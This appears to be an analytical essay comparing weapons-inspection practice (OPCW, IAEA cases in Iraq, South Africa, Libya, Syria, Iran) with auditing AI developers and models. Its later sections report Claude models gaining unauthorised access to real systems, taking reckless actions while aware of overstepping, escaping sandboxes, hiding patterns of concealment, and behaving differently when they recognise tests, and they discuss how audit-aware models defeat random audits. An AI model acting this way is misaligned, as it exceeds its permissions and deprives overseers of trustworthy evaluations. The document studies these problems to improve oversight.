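The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one procedure for declared sites and another for sites that members may have failed to declare. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates that every member must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities each year. Members have declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States destroyed the last of that stockpile in 2023, and inspectors now do much of their routine work in ordinary industry.

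The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, from warfare agents with few other uses to substances that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors regularly visit the few plants in the first group and decide how often to visit those in the second based on risk. For the third group, and for other organic chemical plants above a certain size, a computer selects sites at random, with weights based on regional balance and what the OPCW knows about each site. The treaty caps the number of these randomly selected inspections per site and per country, and gives the host five days' notice. A plant could remove a good deal in that time, but rebuilding a production line to look like something else would be harder.

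The yearly number of inspections is small. The Indian delegation to the OPCW complained that a late draft of the budget included only 210 industry inspections for 2026, compared with the 241 approved for 2027 and usual until a few years ago. Thousands of sites are open to inspection. If there were 4,000, all equally likely to be selected, each would have about a 5 percent chance of a visit in a year. Even if inspectors never missed anything, the loss from being caught would have to be about 18 times the gain to deter a violation. A pesticide company might well lose that much, but a government that ordered the violation might not.

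The treaty provides *challenge inspections* for undeclared sites. Any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

The drafters could grant such wide powers because they also gave the host *managed access*, which lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's schedules or their breakdown products. It can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings to enter rather than all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

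Each of these concessions lowers the detection probability. Inspectors who may choose 10 of 40 buildings have a 25 percent chance of entering the one that hides a violation, and an instrument that reports only listed chemicals cannot reveal a new one. Without the concessions, inspectors would probably have had no access at all. The IAEA made a similar bargain at uranium enrichment plants, where its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice under rules that protect the technology.

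By 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have been enough to deter violations, but other explanations are possible. A government that accuses another may have to reveal the source of its suspicion, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state's position is strengthened. Undeclared items have been found in other ways. In Syria, for example, chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad government told the OPCW about one location in August 2025, according to the OPCW (2026).

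### Deterring an AI company

An AI developer fits the inspection game quite well because it can work out what it would gain by hiding a bad test result, and it has money and a reputation to lose. Suppose that skipping a set of safety tests lets it release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. If discovery would cost it $200 million, it breaks even at a 20 percent chance of discovery. If discovery would cost only a $1 million fine, the break-even chance is 98 percent, and random audits are close to useless.

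The chance of discovery is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds the problem. Suppose a company deliberately trained a hidden behaviour into its models, and a regulator needed a 20 percent chance of discovery. The regulator would have to audit about 35 percent of the models if audits succeeded 58 percent of the time, the rate for AuditBench's best tool. At AuditBench's lowest rate, 22 percent, the regulator would have to audit 91 percent of them.

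Records are easier to check than models, and the mailbox would work for them. A developer could file its training logs and test results as they came in, before it knew which ones a regulator would ask to reproduce. If it had falsified 10 of 200 results, rerunning 42 would give the regulator a 90 percent chance of exposing at least one, provided that a rerun reliably reveals a falsified result. But if it had falsified only the one result that would have stopped the release, the regulator would have to rerun 180 for the same chance of catching it.

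AI audits could use an equivalent of managed access, in which the auditor's tools run on the developer's own machines and send out only agreed results, so that the weights never leave the building. Baker, who considers how governments might verify rules on large training runs, thinks the secrecy problem is manageable if engineers develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But limits on a tool's output also limit what a model audit can reveal. A tool that may report only whether a model has one of 20 listed behaviours gives no information about any other behaviour.

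### Deterring a model

An audit could deter the model itself only if discovery would set back one of the model's goals and the model's behaviour depended on how likely discovery seemed. The second condition may already hold to some extent, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt called its task a benchmark. But that experiment does not show that the prospect of a penalty caused the change, because a habit learned in training would produce the same result.

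Either way, the model resembles the Munich passengers who knew the inspectors by sight. Random audits deter only if the inspected party cannot tell when it is being audited, so if a model can tell, more audits of the same kind will not help.

Penalties also work differently for AI models than for companies. A fine gives a company a reason to behave better without changing the company itself, whereas a developer who catches a model misbehaving usually retrains it, which changes the model. If retraining removes only the forms of the behaviour that the audit detects, the next audit will have a lower detection probability than the last. A model that is due for replacement anyway has little to lose, so its *L* in the game is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 percent.

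### When the flaw is an accident

Deterrence does not apply to a flaw that arose by accident in training and that nobody is trying to hide, because the flaw will be there however likely an audit is. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) separate inspection games from quality control because quality control involves no strategic adversary.

Auditing one model in five at random might keep companies honest, but it would leave accidental flaws in the other four in place. To find those flaws, an auditor has to look at every model that could do serious harm, because the chance of being caught doesn't deter accidents. A 20 percent chance of detection, enough to deter in the earlier example, would miss four accidental flaws in five. However, these audits don't need to be a surprise, and the auditor can look first where flaws have turned up before.

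Although audits cannot deter an accidental flaw, random audits might encourage the developer to train and test carefully, which makes accidents less likely. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, model an employer who cannot see whether an employee is working and dismisses anyone caught shirking. In their model, periodic inspections are best if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Safety work at an AI company is closer to the second case.

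However, if a penalty falls only on companies that knew about a flaw and kept quiet, a developer can avoid the penalty by not looking for flaws.

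## What inspectors concluded about Iraq, South Africa, Libya, Syria and Iran

Weapons inspectors rarely learn whether a negative finding was right. In Iraq, South Africa, Libya and Syria, a war, a confession or a new government later let outsiders check, but Iran's case is still open.

Each of these inspections began with a declaration. A declaration is *correct* if everything in it exists as described, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the listed sites and measuring what is there. To check completeness, they have to look for things that aren't on the list, in places nobody has told them about.

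These five cases are well known because something went wrong or because other governments disputed the findings, so the failures among them don't show how often inspections fail in general. The IAEA draws conclusions about more than 160 states a year, and most of those conclusions are never tested as these were.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had declared its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year, checked the fuel and correctly found that none was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

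The IAEA's agreement with Iraq limited routine inspections to declared material at agreed places. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason, and no government had given it one. Its chance of detecting the secret programme was therefore close to zero.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Iraq's first declaration left out its uranium enrichment programme. The United States, relying partly on an Iraqi defector, told the inspectors where to look. In June they photographed trucks carrying away equipment Iraq had used to separate uranium isotopes, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July. In September inspectors found files on bomb design, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days when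 they refused to return the files.

Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had also planned to make a bomb from the fuel the inspectors were checking, but the war stopped the plan. A correct finding about that fuel could have been out of date before the next visit.

### The missing growth medium

Iraq told UNSCOM that its biological work had been limited to research. Inspectors visited a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said made animal feed, and could not prove otherwise during the visit.

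Inspectors made their breakthrough with a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it can account for. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Iraqi officials claimed that the purchases were for hospitals, but hospitals needed only a small fraction of that amount. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons.

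A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and it led inspectors to a chicken farm holding hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.

This balance was easier to interpret than the plutonium accounts at Rokkasho. The discrepancy was more than 40 percent of the total, far beyond any measurement error, and the purchase figures came from companies that Iraq did not control.

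### Iraq in 2003

By the time UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the IAEA had a coherent picture of the old nuclear programme and had found no sign of a remaining capability. The inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter any site without notice. By then, American and British leaders were asserting that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes.

In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme in about 200 inspections. The agency had also examined the main outside intelligence and concluded that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic, and that Iraq had probably bought disputed aluminium tubes for rockets, not centrifuges. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, had found no active programme either, but reported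 that Iraq still could not account for some of its old stocks.

The United States invaded that month. Its Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with more than a thousand people, drawing on captured files and Iraqi officials in custody. In 2004 the group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and had made no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. Kamel had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

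Different starting points can explain much of the earlier disagreement. Suppose the inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding a revived programme if one existed. After they found nothing, someone who began at even odds should have been about 17 percent sure that there was a programme, and someone who began 90 percent sure should still have been 64 percent sure. If the second person also thought Iraq hid things so well that the inspectors had only a 50 percent chance, the figure would have been 82 percent. The negative finding was correct, but it did little to move people who were already convinced.

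Bad bookkeeping accounted for some of the unexplained stocks. The survey group also learned that Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had later been too frightened to admit it. In the years after the invasion, American troops found thousands of old chemical shells. These dated from before 1991, so they were consistent with the finding that Iraq had not revived its programme, but they would have contradicted a claim that Iraq had no chemical weapons at all.

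### South Africa's production records

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. The country did not mention that some of the highly enriched uranium came from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk first told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart before joining the treaty.

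The inspectors had to establish whether the inventory was complete, which meant working out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made. Its pilot enrichment plant had closed in 1990, but the operators had kept their daily records. The IAEA used these to reconstruct production over more than a decade, checking that

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses.

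The waste is hard to account for because it is a large mass of uranium with a little uranium-235 left in it. If there were 300 tonnes of it, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 concentration would shift the balance by 30 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. The inspectors re-examined the records and the waste with South African help, and the discrepancy shrank to a size they considered reasonable for data of this kind.

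South Africa also let inspectors go to any site they had a reason to visit. After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added weapons specialists to the team, interviewed people who had worked on the bombs and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. South Africa had destroyed most of the design documents, so the team could not check the design work as thoroughly as the rest. In September 1993 the agency reported no indication that the inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme remained.

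No public evidence since then has contradicted this conclusion, which is the best example of a sound negative finding in this group. The 1992 stage of the work, however, shows that a complete inventory of material doesn't establish what people did with it. By then the IAEA had found the list of material consistent with the records, but the government was still hiding what the material had been for.

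### What the IAEA now claims, and for how many states

The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to ask for wider powers. In 1997 its board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, which a state can accept on top of its basic comprehensive safeguards agreement. The protocol requires the state to declare more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium.

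The IAEA words its yearly conclusions according to what it could check. The strongest, the *broader conclusion*, is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws it only if it found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. If it has not finished evaluating whether there are undeclared material or activities, or if the state has no Additional Protocol, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

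| Agreements in force | What the IAEA concluded | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 (for 2025) |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 63 (for 2025) |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 (for 2024) |

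The 2025 figures come from the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), and the 2024 figure comes from Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), which reprints the agency's summary. The table leaves out two groups of states. The agency draws no conclusion for states that still use an outdated agreement for small quantities of material, and a few others have agreements that cover only particular items or facilities.

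A state can also lose the broader conclusion without having done anything wrong. The European Union notes that the IAEA again could not draw it for Ukraine, because the war keeps inspectors from reaching and checking some declared material. The agency had no indication of a problem there.

Even the broader conclusion rests on finding "no indication", so it has a miss rate, which the IAEA does not publish an estimate of. The wording is useful because readers can tell from it which search the agency carried out. Before 1991, the agency's clean reports on Iraq were true of the declared fuel but easy to misread as covering all of Iraq's nuclear activities.

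### Libya's second stockpile

In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The IAEA had been inspecting a declared research reactor in Libya but had not discovered the nuclear weapons programme. American and British intelligence services had found it, and a few weeks before the announcement they arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

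Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,000 empty bombs. OPCW inspectors verified the stock and watched Libya destroy the bombs and, from 2010, some of the agent. They had regular access to the declared sites, but could inspect other sites uninvited only if another member state requested a challenge inspection, and none did.

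After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government told the OPCW that November about a further stock, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Inspectors confirmed it in January 2012. Libya's declaration had therefore been correct in what it listed but incomplete for almost eight years. Libya had volunteered to disarm, let inspectors in and destroyed weapons in front of them, which made the declaration more believable but didn't test whether there was anything else.

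### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the same convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and by June 2014 an international operation had shipped them out of the country.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check whether Syria's declaration was complete by comparing it with samples, documents and interviews. The team found traces of nerve agents where Syria had declared none and asked for explanations, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. Of the 26 issues the team opened, 19 remained unresolved when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had also refused a visa to the team's lead expert, which for long periods kept the team from holding its consultations in Damascus. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that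 Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017, years after Syria had supposedly given up all its stock.

Throughout this period the OPCW told its members that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. It was right, but inspectors did not find out where the weapons were until after the government changed. Almost 13 years after the first declaration, an OPCW team that went to Syria in May 2026 uncovered undeclared munitions, related materials and extensive documents. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the munitions included rockets of the type that Syrian forces had fired at Ghouta. Syria's interim authorities helped the OPCW make the discovery, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

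In July the OPCW restored the voting rights Syria had lost in 2021. By September it had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 24 November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Inspectors are making progress in large part because the new government has every reason to expose what the old one hid. But the new government may not know everything that was hidden, so even an honest declaration could be incomplete.

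The change of government also settled a nuclear dispute. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor, and Assad's government never gave inspectors the answers they wanted. Radio Farda's *آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی* reports that the IAEA now regards its questions about Syria as resolved, with the new government's cooperation.

### Iran's missing stockpile

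The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear work in Iran, with one pause, since 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment site at Natanz. After 2019, inspectors found traces of uranium at other places Iran had never declared. In a May 2025 assessment, the agency tied three of these places to a structured secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* concludes that the agency had clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme. The lack of evidence for a current programme is less reassuring than it sounds, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and inspectors had been unable to visit undeclared places since then.

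For a long time the IAEA could at least vouch for Iran's declared material. In September 2020, for example, its director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency continued to verify that Iran had not diverted declared material and was still evaluating undeclared activities. Crisis Group quotes his statement, which repeats the weaker of the two graded conclusions almost word for word.

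Iran's case got much worse in June 2025. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's June report on Iran, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began on 13 June 2025, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kg. The stock contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

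As of its 1 September 2026 report, the IAEA could not establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The 440.9 kg figure is precise but out of date, because it describes the stockpile on one day in June 2025 and the IAEA has since lost continuity of knowledge.

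Commercial satellite images showed the agency regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that when the bombing started, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its material and would explain them later. So even proof that someone had moved the uranium wouldn't show whether the government was protecting it from bombs or preparing to use it.

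Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says monitoring talks cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors have recently visited only one declared site, the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which the attacks did not damage.

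The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, criticised the June report for giving less detail about the uranium's whereabouts than Grossi had given in interviews. The complaint may be fair, but the report's central statement is right. The IAEA has told its members that it cannot verify either the declared material or the absence of undeclared material, and has listed the access it would need to do so. It has not concluded whether Iran diverted the uranium.

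### What separated the sound findings from the false ones

| Inspection | Access beyond declared sites | Evidence to check the declaration against | What inspectors reported | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear, before 1991 | None in practice | Records of declared material only | Declared fuel all present | Right about the fuel; large secret programme missed |
| Iraq, nuclear, 2002–03 | Any site, without notice | Captured files and years of earlier inspections | No sign of a revived programme | Right |
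| South Africa, 1991–93 | Wide, by invitation | Daily production records | No sign of missing material | Nothing against it |
| Libya, chemical, 2004–11 | None without a challenge | Little beyond the declaration | Declared stock verified | Second stock found |
| Syria, chemical, 2014–24 | Limited and disputed | Samples, interviews, attacks | Declaration not shown to be complete | Right |
| Iran, 2025–26 | None | Figures from June 2025, satellite images | No conclusion possible | Not known |

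Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there are so few cases and any two of them differ in several ways. But some factors explain the outcomes better than others.

Cooperation alone is a poor guide to whether a country has undeclared weapons. Libya cooperated, but its declaration was incomplete. Iraq cooperated late and grudgingly in 2002, yet the inspectors' negative finding was correct. Cooperation mattered a great deal in South Africa, mainly because it gave inspectors records they could test. Those records contained more than ten years of daily entries, which would have been hard to forge consistently.

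Access outside the declared sites looks close to necessary. Inspectors had it for both of the negative findings about a whole country's nuclear programme that held up, and lacked it when both of the misleading declarations went unchallenged. Access was not enough by itself, because Iraq hid its biological programme through four years of inspections under almost unlimited legal powers. The programme was exposed by a second set of figures, which came from suppliers and so did not depend on Iraq's honesty.

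Outside intelligence led to many of the discoveries, including the one in Iraq in 1991 and the interception of Libya's centrifuge parts, but it also produced the worst false alarms. Defectors were similarly mixed. Kamel's defection brought out the truth about Iraq's biological weapons, while an Iraqi in Germany, codenamed Curveball, made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories that helped make the case for war. Tips are most valuable when inspectors can go and look, as they could in early 2003, when they reached the right conclusions about the Niger documents and the aluminium tubes.

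In Libya and Syria, inspectors learned the truth only after the government changed. This suggests that better technique alone is not enough to establish that a determined government has declared all its weapons.

### What a model audit has in place of a declaration

An AI developer could give auditors a kind of declaration, listing the training data, the tasks and scoring rules used to reward the model, every round of later training, and any odd behaviours staff had already noticed. Auditors can check whether the list is correct, but to check whether it is complete they would need the equivalent of South Africa's daily records. Developers already have some records of this kind, because training produces logs automatically and developers usually save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at intervals during training.

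Checkpoints reduce the computation needed to retrain a model and compare the weights, because an auditor can repeat only the training between two checkpoints instead of the whole run. The auditor can also find the interval in which a suspicious behaviour first appeared and read the training data from that interval. This works only if the developer kept enough checkpoints. If it saved one every 100,000 training examples, a round of 6,000 conversations, which is enough to plant a behaviour in AuditBench, would be hidden among the other examples in the interval.

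Auditors should also look for evidence the developer does not control, as UNSCOM did with the growth medium. A cloud company's bills show how much computing power the developer used. Contractors who wrote training examples or scoring rules have their own copies and invoices. Employees can report what the official list omits, if they can do so without losing their jobs. An auditor with access to the data and weights can then test those reports.

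AI auditors cannot do the equivalent of the South African calculation. Physics limits how much uranium-235 a plant can produce from a given amount of feed, but no similar rule connects training data and rewards to the goals a model ends up with. Even complete training records would therefore not settle whether the model has a hidden goal.

In Iraq, Libya and Syria, somebody knew what the government's declaration left out, so a defector, a captured file or a new government could reveal it. But if an AI model acquired a goal by accident in training, everyone at its developer may be unaware of it. The developer could hand over everything it has in good faith, like a new government that has inherited an old arsenal, and the auditor could question only the model about the goal.

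Auditors could nonetheless adopt the IAEA's graded wording now. An auditor who could only chat with a model might report that the tests found none of the behaviours on a stated list. One who also had the weights, training data, checkpoints and free access to staff might report finding no indication of any undeclared goal. If the developer changed the model or withdrew access, the auditor would give the date of the last finding and decline to issue a new one, as the IAEA has done with Iran's uranium.

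## How audits of AI models argue that a flaw is absent

The IAEA grades its conclusions by what it was able to check, while Anthropic grades its own by how large it thinks the risk is. When Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes a *system card* describing its tests. It also publishes *risk reports*, in which it argues from those tests and other evidence for an overall rating. It uses *misalignment* to mean goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend. For most of 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models "very low", and since August it has rated that risk "low".

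### What Anthropic looked for in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Anthropic drew on its experience with earlier models and checked the tasks and data used in training. It also assessed how well the model could reason without writing its reasoning down, keep a secret, and act carefully and decisively. A model that can't keep a secret would have trouble hiding a goal, so these assessments help show whether the rest of the search could have found a hidden goal.

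According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, tools that read the model's internals regularly revealed patterns for rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goal and concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors that it considered harmless in this model but unacceptable for more capable ones.

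The positive findings make the negative one more believable because they show that the tools can detect things the model does not write. But those findings concern particular bad actions, which an auditor can use to decide where to look. A goal that had not yet led to a bad action would have given the auditors no such starting point.

### Eight claims in the August risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* listed "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" among its findings. The August 2026 report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model, is more guarded and bases its case on eight claims.

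| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3. Severe misalignment across many situations that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations | Low |
| 5. Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
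| 6. Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen | Yes |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

Only claims 1 and 3 are close to negative findings about the models themselves. Several others concern how much harm a flaw would do and whether the company would stop it, so a model with a hidden flaw could still receive a "low" rating.

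A model with strong covert capabilities could undermine Anthropic's checks without leaving evidence. Most of the argument depends on claim 1, because finding no evidence of misbehaviour is informative only if misbehaviour would leave some. The first limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that this claim may be wrong. Suppose that one misaligned model in ten could evade all the checks, and that the checks would catch 95 percent of the rest. A clean result would then lower a 10 percent suspicion of misalignment to about 1.6 percent, compared with about 0.55 percent if no model could evade the checks.

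Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments, none of which it considers strong enough to justify "very unlikely" alone. It has seen no such misalignment in earlier models. When its researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave across many situations, the results were easy to notice. It thinks its ordinary training is somewhat unlikely to have produced such a flaw, and its tests of the finished models found none. Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But the arguments from earlier models and from the tests both assume that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, so a model that hid its misalignment well could defeat both. The models trained to misbehave may also have been easier to spot than a model whose flaw arose in ordinary training.

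Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, with access to internal documents, staff messages and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes and that Anthropic published its criticisms. The model called the draft largely faithful but judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which weakens any clean result from those evaluations. The model also pointed out a conflict of interest, since it was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. That is a good reason to discount its praise, but less so its criticisms.

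### A search that missed an incident

According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

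Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the fourth case in that set in August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The scan may have worked well on the transcripts it covered, but it was incomplete, like an inspection of every declared site in a country that has an undeclared one.

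Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a detection probability as low as 47 percent. The four incidents were also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them and they all came from evaluations built by the same partner.

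The AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people was a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, 13 runs would have a 95 percent chance of showing the behaviour at least once. A short test could therefore have caught it, but only if the model was in a similar situation, with real internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off.

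The pre-release assessment had found signs of the underlying tendency. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the company's internal tools indicated the model was aware that it was overstepping. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the AISI transcripts when it published the August risk report.

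### Comparing each model with the last

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argues by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated very low in risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, carries over the "low" rating from the August report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the alignment risk section of the latest card a "delta", an update on what has changed.

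This saves work, and a comparison is a good way to find something new. However, it would miss a flaw that the whole family of models shares. A comparison also becomes outdated when its starting point does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. So when Anthropic raised its risk rating for Mythos 5 in August, the "very low" rating that the Opus 5 card relied on was out of date after only weeks.

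For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic again combined behavioural tests with tools that read the model's internals. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to break out of its sandbox in controlled tests. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in TrustList's software directory, the company concluded that high-stakes risks from misalignment remained low and that the model did at least as well as Anthropic's recent models on most alignment measures.

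The comparison is harder to interpret because the models are also becoming more aware that they are being tested. As cheema reports, the share of audit transcripts in which this awareness seemed to affect the model's choices rose from 32 percent for Opus 5 in July to 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. A later model could therefore score better because it behaves better or because it recognises more of the tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that weaken its own findings that flaws are absent.

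### How far to rely on internal tools

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for looking inside AI models. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internals produce its answers. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan for models and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Supporters of this approach argue that a deceptive model can produce whatever answers its developers want, but that the computation behind those answers would be much harder to fake.

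Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to agree, but by 2025 he doubted that interpretability would ever provide highly reliable safeguards. He argued that researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism but can hardly prove that none exists, because they may have missed one. Nobody knows whether understanding 90 percent of a model would be enough, or whether it would take 99.99 percent.

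In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda also warned that the same result can have several explanations. Researchers had edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when asked for directions it described the train journey to Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another, but it had apparently added a very strong new association on top of the old one. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks many attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge suppress it in the same way, and that someone with full control of the model can easily undo this. An auditor who checks whether a developer has removed a hidden behaviour could also mistake suppression for removal.

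One reply to Nanda is that researchers could run only the part of a model they understand, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Nanda answered that the part they think they understand could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact values of the rebuilt activations. Another objection is that companies train a model's answers heavily to sound friendly but put much less pressure on its internals. Black-box methods might therefore work worse on commercial models than on the specially trained ones in studies such as AuditBench, where they did best. Mythos Preview showed patterns of concealment that did not appear in its written reasoning, which supports this objection.

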